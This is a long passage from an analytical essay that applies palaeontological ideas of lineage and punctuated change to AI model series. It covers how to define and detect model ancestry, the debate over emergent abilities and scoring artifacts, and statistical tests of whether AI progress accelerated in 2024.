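Even if unbranched lineages sometimes change in bursts, such bursts may be rare. Stanley (2025) argues in *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid* that species last too long and change too slowly for unbranched evolution to have produced the new families that arose in short intervals. Stanley also points to living fossils, groups that have changed very little over a very long time with few branchings. If single lineages often went through bursts, these groups should have had time for several.

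This is a reasonable argument against Malmgren and colleagues' suggestion that punctuated gradualism might be the norm, at least outside the plankton. It would be more convincing if one chose the groups for having few species and only then checked how much they had changed, since biologists tend to call something a living fossil because it looks so much like its ancestors. We also can't infer what happened in any one group from low average rates across many.

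## What makes a series of AI models one lineage

When palaeontologists trace a species up through a sediment core, they assume that the shells in each layer descend from shells like those in the layer below. They can be wrong in a particular case, as they may have been with *G. tumida*, but they agree on what descent means. AI developers can make one model from another in several ways, and it isn't obvious which of these count as descent.

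At least four things can connect a new model to an earlier one. The new model may have the same product name. It may have inherited the earlier model's weights, meaning that training started from a copy of them and not from random numbers. It may have inherited the recipe, which is the combination of data, code and methods that produced the earlier model. Or the two may simply come from the same developer. In the easiest cases all four hold, but often they disagree:

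| Case | Same name | Inherited weights | Inherited recipe | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains its existing model further | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer pretrains a new base model and keeps the old name | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| A developer releases small and large versions together | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A company trains a fresh network on a rival's outputs | No | No | Only some data | No |
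| A hobbyist merges two companies' models | No | Yes, from both | Partly | No |

### Where the criteria disagree

The product name is the easiest criterion to apply and the least informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sounds like an update to GPT-5, but in April 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "a new base, as a new pre-train". *GPT 6*, a log of reports on the site LifeArchitect, includes this remark and quotes a news report that OpenAI had not decided whether to call a later model, Astra, GPT-6 or GPT-5.7. Astra was already in testing by then, so the choice of name would not have changed how OpenAI had made it.

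Small and large versions of a model usually share a name, a developer and a recipe, but networks of different sizes cannot simply start from the same weights. Developers sometimes make the small version by pruning the large one, which means deleting some of its weights, so the small version inherits the rest. Otherwise, neither version inherits weights from the other. A series that uses the small version one year and the large version the next will show a jump that does not reflect progress, much as a changing mixture of two plankton forms can look like evolution.

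In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up quite specific traits from the teacher even if it starts from random weights or an unrelated model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes an experiment with a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words that lets a model's owner recognise its text. The researchers had watermarked teachers continue 40,000 short passages, then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on the results. They detected the watermark in 79% of texts from one teacher's student and 81% from another's, compared with about 1% for students of unwatermarked teachers.

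The teachers were mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their parts, and the watermark worked through those parts. The student had no such parts, so it must have learned the preference from the text alone. Its weights descended from Llama 3, but it got some of its habits from the teacher. Biologists would probably compare this to learning or infection more readily than to ancestry, but a capability might pass between lines in the same way. If a model suddenly improves after training on a stronger model's outputs, part of the explanation lies outside its lineage.

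Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The merged model has more than one parent, so the family history is no longer a tree. The four-cell table of tempo and mode does not cover merging, because it records only whether a lineage splits. Species sometimes hybridise, and a merged model is perhaps best treated as a hybrid that belongs to each parent's line.

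### A released model cannot evolve

A released checkpoint never changes, because altering any of its weights produces another checkpoint. This stasis follows from the definition of a checkpoint, so it isn't evidence about how AI models develop. Only the series can change, so it corresponds to the lineage, with each checkpoint corresponding to the sample of shells from one layer.

According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, lets the model apply it. A better harness can raise a model's score without any change to its weights, so a fair series has to keep the harness the same or at least record when it changed.

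Fixed checkpoints also make graphs of AI progress misleading. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each scores five points higher than the last. A graph of the best score available on each day will be a staircase, flat for six months and then vertical. The progress looks punctuated even though the developer is improving at a steady rate, because the flat stretches show only that nobody released a model. Finding stasis in the palaeontologists' sense requires several successive releases with little or no net change between them.

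### Transformation, replacement and old stock

In an unbranched lineage of animals, the older form disappears because its members die and their offspring differ from them. An older AI model does not have to disappear, because a developer who trains a checkpoint further works on a copy and the original remains on disk. If the survival of the older form always meant that a lineage had branched, every update to a model would be a branching event.

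The test needs to be stricter for AI. An old model that is still on sale resembles a persisting ancestor in some respects: people use it, it competes with its successor for customers, and researchers can test the two side by side. But a species that survives beside its descendant is a breeding population, so it could have changed but didn't, or it could have given rise to other species. An old checkpoint that nobody trains further can do neither, and is only a product that the developer has not yet withdrawn.

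A more useful rule is that a lineage has branched when two lines from a common source are both still being developed. Under this rule, a developer creates a branch if it starts a separate series of reasoning models while still updating its general model. Continuing to sell last year's model to customers who do not want to switch does not create a branch, because the old model is no longer being developed.

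When a developer moves on from an old model, it has transformed the model if it trained the same weights further, and replaced it if it pretrained a new network, gave it the old name and retired the old model. As with the plankton sweeps, the two can look identical from outside.

An open model can persist as an ancestor because anyone can download its weights. Other people continue to produce descendants from it long after its developer has stopped working on it.

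### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of such descendants is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, for which Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They drew family trees from the many records that name a model's parent. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned versions, which people had trained further, and the others were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

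This broad, shallow shape seems to be common, although some lines reach nearly 40 generations. The study counts 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Leaving merges aside, each model has at most one parent, so each chain represents one fine-tuned model whose parent was also fine-tuned. These make up about 21% of the fine-tuned models counted, and the other 79% came directly from a model with no recorded parent. Most development in this population therefore branches from a few persistent ancestors, and long unbranched lines are unusual.

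The rate at which ancestors produce descendants changes over time. The ten largest trees followed S-shaped curves, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely related models resemble each other. They treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA and compared the terms in it. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child changes a random 10% of its parent's traits, it will match the parent on 90% of them and a sibling on only about 81%. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction.

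A child model had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of cases and a different task in 23%. Languages drifted consistently towards English, and licences from restrictive to permissive. Laufer and colleagues interpret these shifts as a response to environmental pressures, such as the market.

About 30% of the derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation, so siblings may look alike partly because their makers used the same software to generate those descriptions. The study is good evidence about the shape of the family trees, but it can't be used to determine whether capability jumps when a line branches, because the metadata contain no capability scores.

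The trees also depend on what people choose to record and what counts as a parent. Laufer and colleagues put the 0.5-billion- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 in separate families because each has its own base model. They left merges out of their analysis of resemblance, describing merging as a kind of sexual reproduction and noting that it is still much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. If merging becomes popular, they expect that nearly all models could end up connected in one enormous network, which would make families of little use for dividing models up.

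### Testing for shared weights

When nobody has recorded a model's parents, its weights can provide evidence of its lineage. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) defines two checkpoints as related if both inherited weights from a common ancestor, through fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or similar steps. Under this definition, merged models have partial lineage, and a student model trained from newly initialized weights is unrelated to its teacher even if it imitates the teacher perfectly.

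Their test relies on the way modern networks are built. Each block of the network receives a list of numbers and adds a correction to it. Multiplying together the matrices that compute the correction gives a single square matrix *M* with *d* rows, which splits into two parts:

*M* = (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I* + *E*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Training strengthens the first part in every network of this design, so that part gives no information about ancestry. The remainder, *E*, is specific to the checkpoint. Thakur and Khoury compare the remainders of two models block by block and average the results to get a score, which is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They call two models related if their score is higher than the reference model's highest score against a set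 of independently trained models.

In a benchmark of small language models with about 30 million parameters, the score perfectly separated 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones, including three distilled students. It also correctly classified ten public models with the design of Meta's LLaMA 2, three of them descendants and seven not. Shuffling or rescaling a model's internal units, which someone might do to hide its origin, doesn't affect what the model does. These changes defeated or weakened several rival tests but left the score unchanged.

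Researchers can check for inherited weights with this test, which is a large advantage over the other criteria. But the test requires access to the weights and works only on networks of the same depth and width. The longest retraining in the language-model benchmark was one extra pass through the training text after an original three, so it is unclear how well the signal would survive a much heavier update. The score is also symmetric, so it cannot distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. Researchers need release dates or other records to determine whether two related models belong to one unbranched line.

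### Inferring ancestry from outputs

For most leading models the weights are secret, and outsiders have only the outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. They treated each model as a population, each short prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They gave every model the same 128 prompts, 32 times each, and recorded the first few characters of the replies. The similarity of two models is

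*S* = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the two models give a particular continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance between them is −log *S*. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations, which the first model gives 90% and 10% of the time and the second gives 60% and 40% of the time. Then *S* is about 0.89 and the distance is about 0.12. If the models never agreed, *S* would be 0 and the distance infinite.

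A standard algorithm turns the table of distances into a tree. To test the method, Yax and colleagues took nine models in the Mistral family whose makers had disclosed their ancestry, and ran it on the five that had no descendants in the group. It recovered the true tree exactly with math prompts, but with code prompts it got the branching right and put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped them into their known families.

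The method also grouped some unrelated models. It mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different developers but were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages. The method evidently responds to shared data as well as shared weights. This is useful for studying training recipes, but it means that closeness in the tree does not prove descent. Closed chat models are also hard to compare because their providers insert hidden text around each prompt, so two models given the same prompt may receive different input.

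Comparing a model with its own descendants also complicates the trees. Biologists' algorithms place every species they compare at the tip of a branch, on the assumption that the common ancestors are extinct. The study included both Mistral 7B and two of its descendants, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, so the algorithm cannot put Mistral 7B at the fork where it belongs.

A later study, *LLM DNA* (2025), built a tree from a different measure of how models behave. Without using release dates, it broadly recovered the order in which families had appeared, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The longer branches for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma suggested that they had evolved faster than Llama. But branch length measures how much behaviour changed, and calculating a rate also requires the elapsed time. Dated models along each branch would be needed to show whether the change was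 steady or came in a burst.

Researchers have continued to refine these methods. *Stemma* (2026) reduces a model's answers to a small set of choices, so that differences in wording matter less, and looks for fine patterns in those choices that derived models tend to inherit and independent ones rarely reproduce. *TokenPrint* (2026) needs only 250 runs of each model and works even when models share no weights. It treats the similarities it finds as leads for more targeted tests, which seems right. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that pick the most similar candidate as the parent, because they give no statistical guarantee. These methods also work poorly for merged models, which have no single parent.

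### The European Commission's test

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators have had to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Under their broad definition, a model begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, belongs to the same model.

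A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Another company that trains it further with 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes on a provider's duties for the result, because it has used more than a third of the original amount (2 × 10²⁴). If the original developer does the same work, it still has the same model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original amount uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³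 for others.

The guidelines treat inheritance much as Thakur and Khoury do. When a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. In distillation, the computation that trained the teacher need not count towards the student's total. However, if the student learns from generated text that is not public, the computation used to generate that text does count.

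The one-third rule was meant to assign responsibilities, and few modifications were expected to meet it at first. It is flawed as a test of biological-style lineage, because two identical networks can have different legal status depending on who trained them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Their rule for when a new model begins is more useful. A new pretraining run starts a new model, whatever its name, and further training by the same developer does not.

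### Strict and loose lineages

No single criterion suits every purpose, but two combinations cover most of what people mean when they talk about a line of models.

In the strict sense, a lineage is a series of models in which each model after the first starts from the weights of the one before. It begins with a pretraining run, continues through every update to the resulting weights, and ends when training on them stops for good. A newly pretrained base model begins another strict lineage, and so does a student model trained from newly initialized weights.

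In the loose sense, a lineage is a series of models from one developer, each built on a revised version of the same recipe and meant to succeed the last. Each model may be trained from scratch. Small and large versions belong to the same lineage, but a fair comparison over time follows one size or rank, such as the developer's most capable model at each date.

There is a good argument that the loose sense of lineage, in which models share a training recipe, is closer to biological evolution than the strict sense, in which the same weights are trained further. A foal grows its own muscles by following inherited instructions, much as a new network learns from scratch by following an inherited recipe. Continuing to train the same weights is more like the development of one animal than like reproduction.

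The comparison is imperfect because a recipe is much less stable than a genome. Developers can rewrite any part of it between one model and the next, or take methods from a rival, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell how much has stayed the same. If a lineage can include any amount of revision, the loose sense means only that the models have the same developer. Inherited weights are much easier to identify, at least for people who have access to them.

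Most evidence about sudden gains, however, concerns loose lineages. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code, and argues that progress on this measure is central to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) treats 13 of these models, starting with GPT-3.5, as one series and fits a trend to it. The series is a strict lineage only if OpenAI made each base model by training the previous one further, but it is a reasonable loose lineage as long as the recipe developed continuously. If OpenAI switched to a substantially different recipe partway through, the series would combine two lineages, and a change in the trend could mark the switch.

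The choice of sense also determines what a jump is evidence of. If a newly pretrained model scores far higher than its predecessor and the developer abandons the old weights, this is a replacement in the strict sense but rapid change within one unbranched lineage in the loose sense. If the jump comes from further training of the same weights, it is unbranched change in both senses. If the developer keeps building successors to the old model alongside the new one, the loose lineage has branched, whether or not the two lines share weights.

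## Telling a capability jump from steady growth

The same series of AI models can look punctuated on one graph and steady on another. Unlike a shell's width, which anyone can measure in millimetres, a benchmark score depends on what someone decides should earn a point, and that decision alone can produce a jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

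| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, the average number of correct steps rises by 24%, while the share of completed tasks rises more than eightfold. If the rows were four successive models, progress would look slow in the middle column and like a breakthrough in the last, and both columns would be accurate. The share of completed tasks is the more useful measure for someone who needs the task done, since nine correct steps out of ten may be useless, but the number of correct steps is a better guide to whether the models themselves changed abruptly.

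A short test makes the effect stronger. A model that gets half its steps right completes about one task in a thousand, so on a test of 100 tasks it will usually score zero and seem to have no ability. A series of such models would look like stasis even if each was better than the last.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Machine-learning researchers have argued about this effect for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On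 MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

These comparisons are between model sizes, and the small GPT-3 was closer to a parallel version of the large one than to a predecessor. An emergent ability becomes a jump within a lineage only when one release is below the threshold for that ability and the next is above it.

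Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. On six tasks they measured the loss, which improves whenever a model gives the right answer a higher probability, even if a wrong answer is still more likely. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near zero. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps in which errors could compound.

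Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into predictions. Assume that a model's error on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows. A model with *N* parameters then gets one token right with probability

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. It gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability of about *p*^*L*, which stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. The token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, is about *L*(1 − *p*). That falls only in proportion to the error.

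"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady growth look like a jump, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the correct answer, improved smoothly for the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

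They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there by hand appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the correct option gets the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, its jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image classifiers that improved smoothly, by giving credit for a set of images only if the network classified every one correctly.

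Choosing results because they show a jump adds to the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations. If noise produced a convincing jump in one combination out of a thousand, there would be 88 such jumps. Anyone who picks a benchmark because a model family's score on it has just risen sharply also risks mistaking noise for a jump in capability.

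The replies were of two kinds. Some people defended the strict metrics. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei argues that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, and the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that nobody can yet say in advance which metrics will show a jump, so the abilities remain unpredictable. These are fair points about usefulness and forecasting, but the networks may still have been improving steadily underneath.

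Others replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes, which is a stronger objection to the mirage argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score against pretraining loss for checkpoints saved during training, using MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval. All three measures began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and lists translation and modular arithmetic among the counterexamples.

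The survey also criticizes the emergence score used in the BIG-Bench analysis. For a rising series, the score is the total range divided by the typical step, which is the square root of the median squared step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a typical step of 10, so their emergence score is 8.5, which was too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%. A perfectly steady series of *n* models gets an emergence score of *n* − 1, so ten models improving in equal steps would get 9, more than the four models with the jump.

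Scoring therefore explains many of the published jumps, probably including most of those on BIG-Bench, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some earlier claims looked like mirages, and wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, sensibly considers a claim stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and subset of the data, and if someone can point to a mechanism.

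### One training run per model

Both sides had mostly compared one trained network at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 200 different random seeds at each size. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

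At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

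Suppose that a successful training run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5, and that the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average scores are 13.5, 30.5, 47.5, 64.5 and 81.5, which form a straight line. These averages hide the two outcomes, just as the average of a mixed sample of plankton can hide two forms. A developer who trains one network at each size will see only scores of 5 and 90. If the scores switch from 5 to 90 at the third size, the developer may well conclude that something special happened there.

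The cluster of successful runs did appear suddenly as networks grew, once they had three layers or two attention heads (the parts that pick out relevant earlier text) per layer. But most runs still failed at that size, so anyone testing a single series of models would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained 80 copies on a mix of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the copies scored about zero on MMLU because they could not answer in the required format. With 10%, their scores split into two clusters. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The pretraining loss showed no clusters.

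Scrambling two layers only crudely approximates training a model again from scratch. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs, ten at each of five sizes of the open model family Pythia. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some of the smaller models never did.

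Nobody has run anything similar on the largest models, where success may be close to certain for most skills. Still, a released model usually comes from one pretraining run, so part of any jump between two releases may be due to chance.

### Months, computation or release number

The horizontal axis can create a jump too. Here is an invented family:

| Release | Month | Training computation | Score |
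|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 8 | 35 |
| 5 | 42 | 128 | 55 |

The scores rise by five points three times and then by twenty when they are plotted by release number. But the last model took two years, so the scores rise by a steady five points every six months when they are plotted by date. They also rise by five points for every doubling of computation.

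Comparing the tempo of change in AI models with that in fossils requires dates. Release numbers are a poor guide to the time between models, just as depths in a sediment core turned out to be a poor guide to years when MacLeod redated Site 214. Release dates aren't ideal either, because a developer may finish a model long before releasing it.

Plotting scores against training computation instead of date helps explain why a jump happened. If the jump disappears, the developer used more computation, and if it remains, something else about how the model was built probably changed. Those other changes matter a good deal. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed at about chance, while Google's later PaLM did better with 62 billion parameters and less training computation. They suggest better data and a different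 design as possible reasons.

### Gaps between releases

Malmgren and colleagues required a punctuation to take less than 1% of the descendant's lifetime. For a model family that lasts three years, 1% is about 11 days.

A record of releases can't meaningfully pass or fail that test. If a developer releases a model every four months, outsiders know only that a change happened sometime in a four-month gap, which is 11% of the three years and exceeds even the looser limit of 10%. Every change therefore fails if the whole gap counts as its duration, and passes if only the release day counts. Such a series can at most support Hunt's verdict of a punctuation too quick to sample.

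A developer could tell a jump from steady growth much better by testing the checkpoints it saves during training, much as Malmgren and colleagues sampled their core more densely across the transition.

Sparse sampling also distorts comparisons between model sizes. The four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues included one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion but none in between, and almost any curve looks like a jump across a 26-fold gap.

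Some graphs show only the models that set a new record. Each point is then higher than the one before, so a long period of stasis would appear only as a gap between two points.

### Floors, ceilings and false stasis

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, and no model can score more than 100%. Because of these limits, steady growth in capability can look exactly like punctuated gradualism in the test scores.

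Suppose a model can solve a four-choice question with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−θ), where θ is its ability, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If its ability rises from −6 to 6 in steps of 2, its expected scores are 25%, 26%, 34%, 63%, 91%, 99% and 100%. The scores barely change at first, then rise quickly and level off, entirely because of how the test converts ability into scores.

Researchers can partly correct for this with item response theory, which estimates a model's ability, θ, directly from a mix of easy and hard questions. In one common version, each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))). This removes the floor and the ceiling as long as some questions are hard enough for the best models and some are easy enough for the worst.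 However, the units of θ are a convention, so equal steps in θ need not represent equal gains in ability.

A model family that has outgrown its test will seem to have stopped improving, and new models keep reaching the limits of their tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

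Steady exponential growth can also look like a long standstill followed by a sudden jump. If a model family's time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every seven months, it reaches 64 minutes after three and a half years and 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours) after seven. On a graph with a linear scale, the first half of that history stays within the bottom 1.6% of the vertical axis, so the curve looks almost flat before it rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line because the growth rate never changed.

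Stretching or compressing the vertical axis can make slow change look fast, but it cannot make a rising series flat or a flat series rise, unless the test has hit a floor or a ceiling. A finding of stasis, meaning no net change, is therefore much safer than a finding of slow change, so the long flat stretch is the part of the punctuated pattern to check first. A line that climbs slowly and then faster has no flat stretch, and its faster part does not count as a burst until it ends.

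### Fitting a line, a step and a break

Hunt's way of comparing models of fossil series works for releases as well. A straight line stands for steady growth. A step, with one level before a certain date and another after it, is stasis with a jump too quick to sample. A line with a break rises at one rate until a certain date and at another from then on, which is acceleration. Each also needs one parameter for the size of the noise. The AICc penalties are as follows:

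| Model | Parameters | Penalty with 12 releases | Penalty with 30 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Step | 4 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| Line with a break | 5 | 20.0 | 12.5 |

With 12 releases, the broken line starts 11 points behind the straight one. The score counts twice the log-likelihood, so to tie, the broken line must raise the log-likelihood by 5.5, which makes the observed scores about 245 times as probable. If the noise is normally distributed, this means reducing the sum of squared errors by 60%. With 30 releases, the log-likelihood must rise by about 2.8, which means reducing the sum of squared errors by 17%. A step requires a smaller rise in log-likelihood, about 2.4 with 12 releases and 1.3 with 30.

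Most model families have had too few releases for this to work well. In the earlier example of five releases, with scores of 20%, 22%, 21%, 23% and 70%, the leap is obvious without statistics, but the AICc formula divides by zero for a step model with five data points. The method can't be used to tell whether the family had been in stasis or had only paused briefly.

The penalty is also too small for curves with a break. The formula counts the date of the break as one parameter, but the software tries many dates and keeps the best, which gives the curve more freedom than an ordinary parameter would. All three curves also assume that the noise in one release is independent of the noise in the next. If developers build each model on the last, good and bad luck will accumulate as in a random walk, and a broken line will often fit a random walk better than a straight one does, even when the underlying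 trend has no break.

### The acceleration of 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI reported the best-known break in AI progress, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its analysts took 149 models dated from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. They fitted a straight line and a line with one break to these scores, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The widely quoted 90% acceleration comes from the ratio of these two rates, 1.85.

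The size and date of the speed-up are quite uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold for the speed-up and between March 2023 and August 2024 for the break. The broken line scored better than the straight one on the basic Akaike criterion (43.6 against 48.8, where lower is better), which makes it 13.5 times as well supported. The Bayesian information criterion, which is stricter, gave a factor of 5.7.

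Those figures omit the correction for small samples, which is large for 17 points. With that correction (AICc) and the noise parameter counted, the broken line must improve the log-likelihood by 3.8 units to tie with a line with no break. It improved it by 4.6, so it is only about 2.2 times as well supported. On this evidence alone, an acceleration in 2024 was more likely than not, but far from established.

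The scores may also show a slowdown that neither line can represent. GPT-4 set a record of 125.8 in March 2023, and by April 2024 the record had risen only to 127.3. In the year before GPT-4, it had risen by about seven points. Those 13 months are the nearest thing to stasis in the series, and they come just before the supposed break. But GPT-4's uncertainty range is 114.6 to 132.7, so the slowdown may be noise.

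Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months, so an extra parameter helped only if it improved the predictions. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew straight lines between records so that a period with many releases would not look like faster progress just because it had more points.

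Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of lines predicted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not clearly show whether there was a sharp break.

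The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that developers have not focused their recent training on conditions like these, and that a break would be hard to detect because only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. The speed-up may therefore be real but limited to some abilities, just as one trait in a fossil lineage can change while another continues as before.

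### METR's time horizons

Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, about 40%, with the break in October 2024. Because these estimates are in minutes, they seem easier to interpret than an index, but the choice of tasks affects them a good deal. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher late ones make a steeper line:

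| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old estimates before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter with each later starting date, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But the periods overlap, and the later ones contain fewer models. For models from 2023 onwards, the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, which is large compared with an acceleration of 40%.

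The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a model that crosses the flat region can appear to jump in capability.

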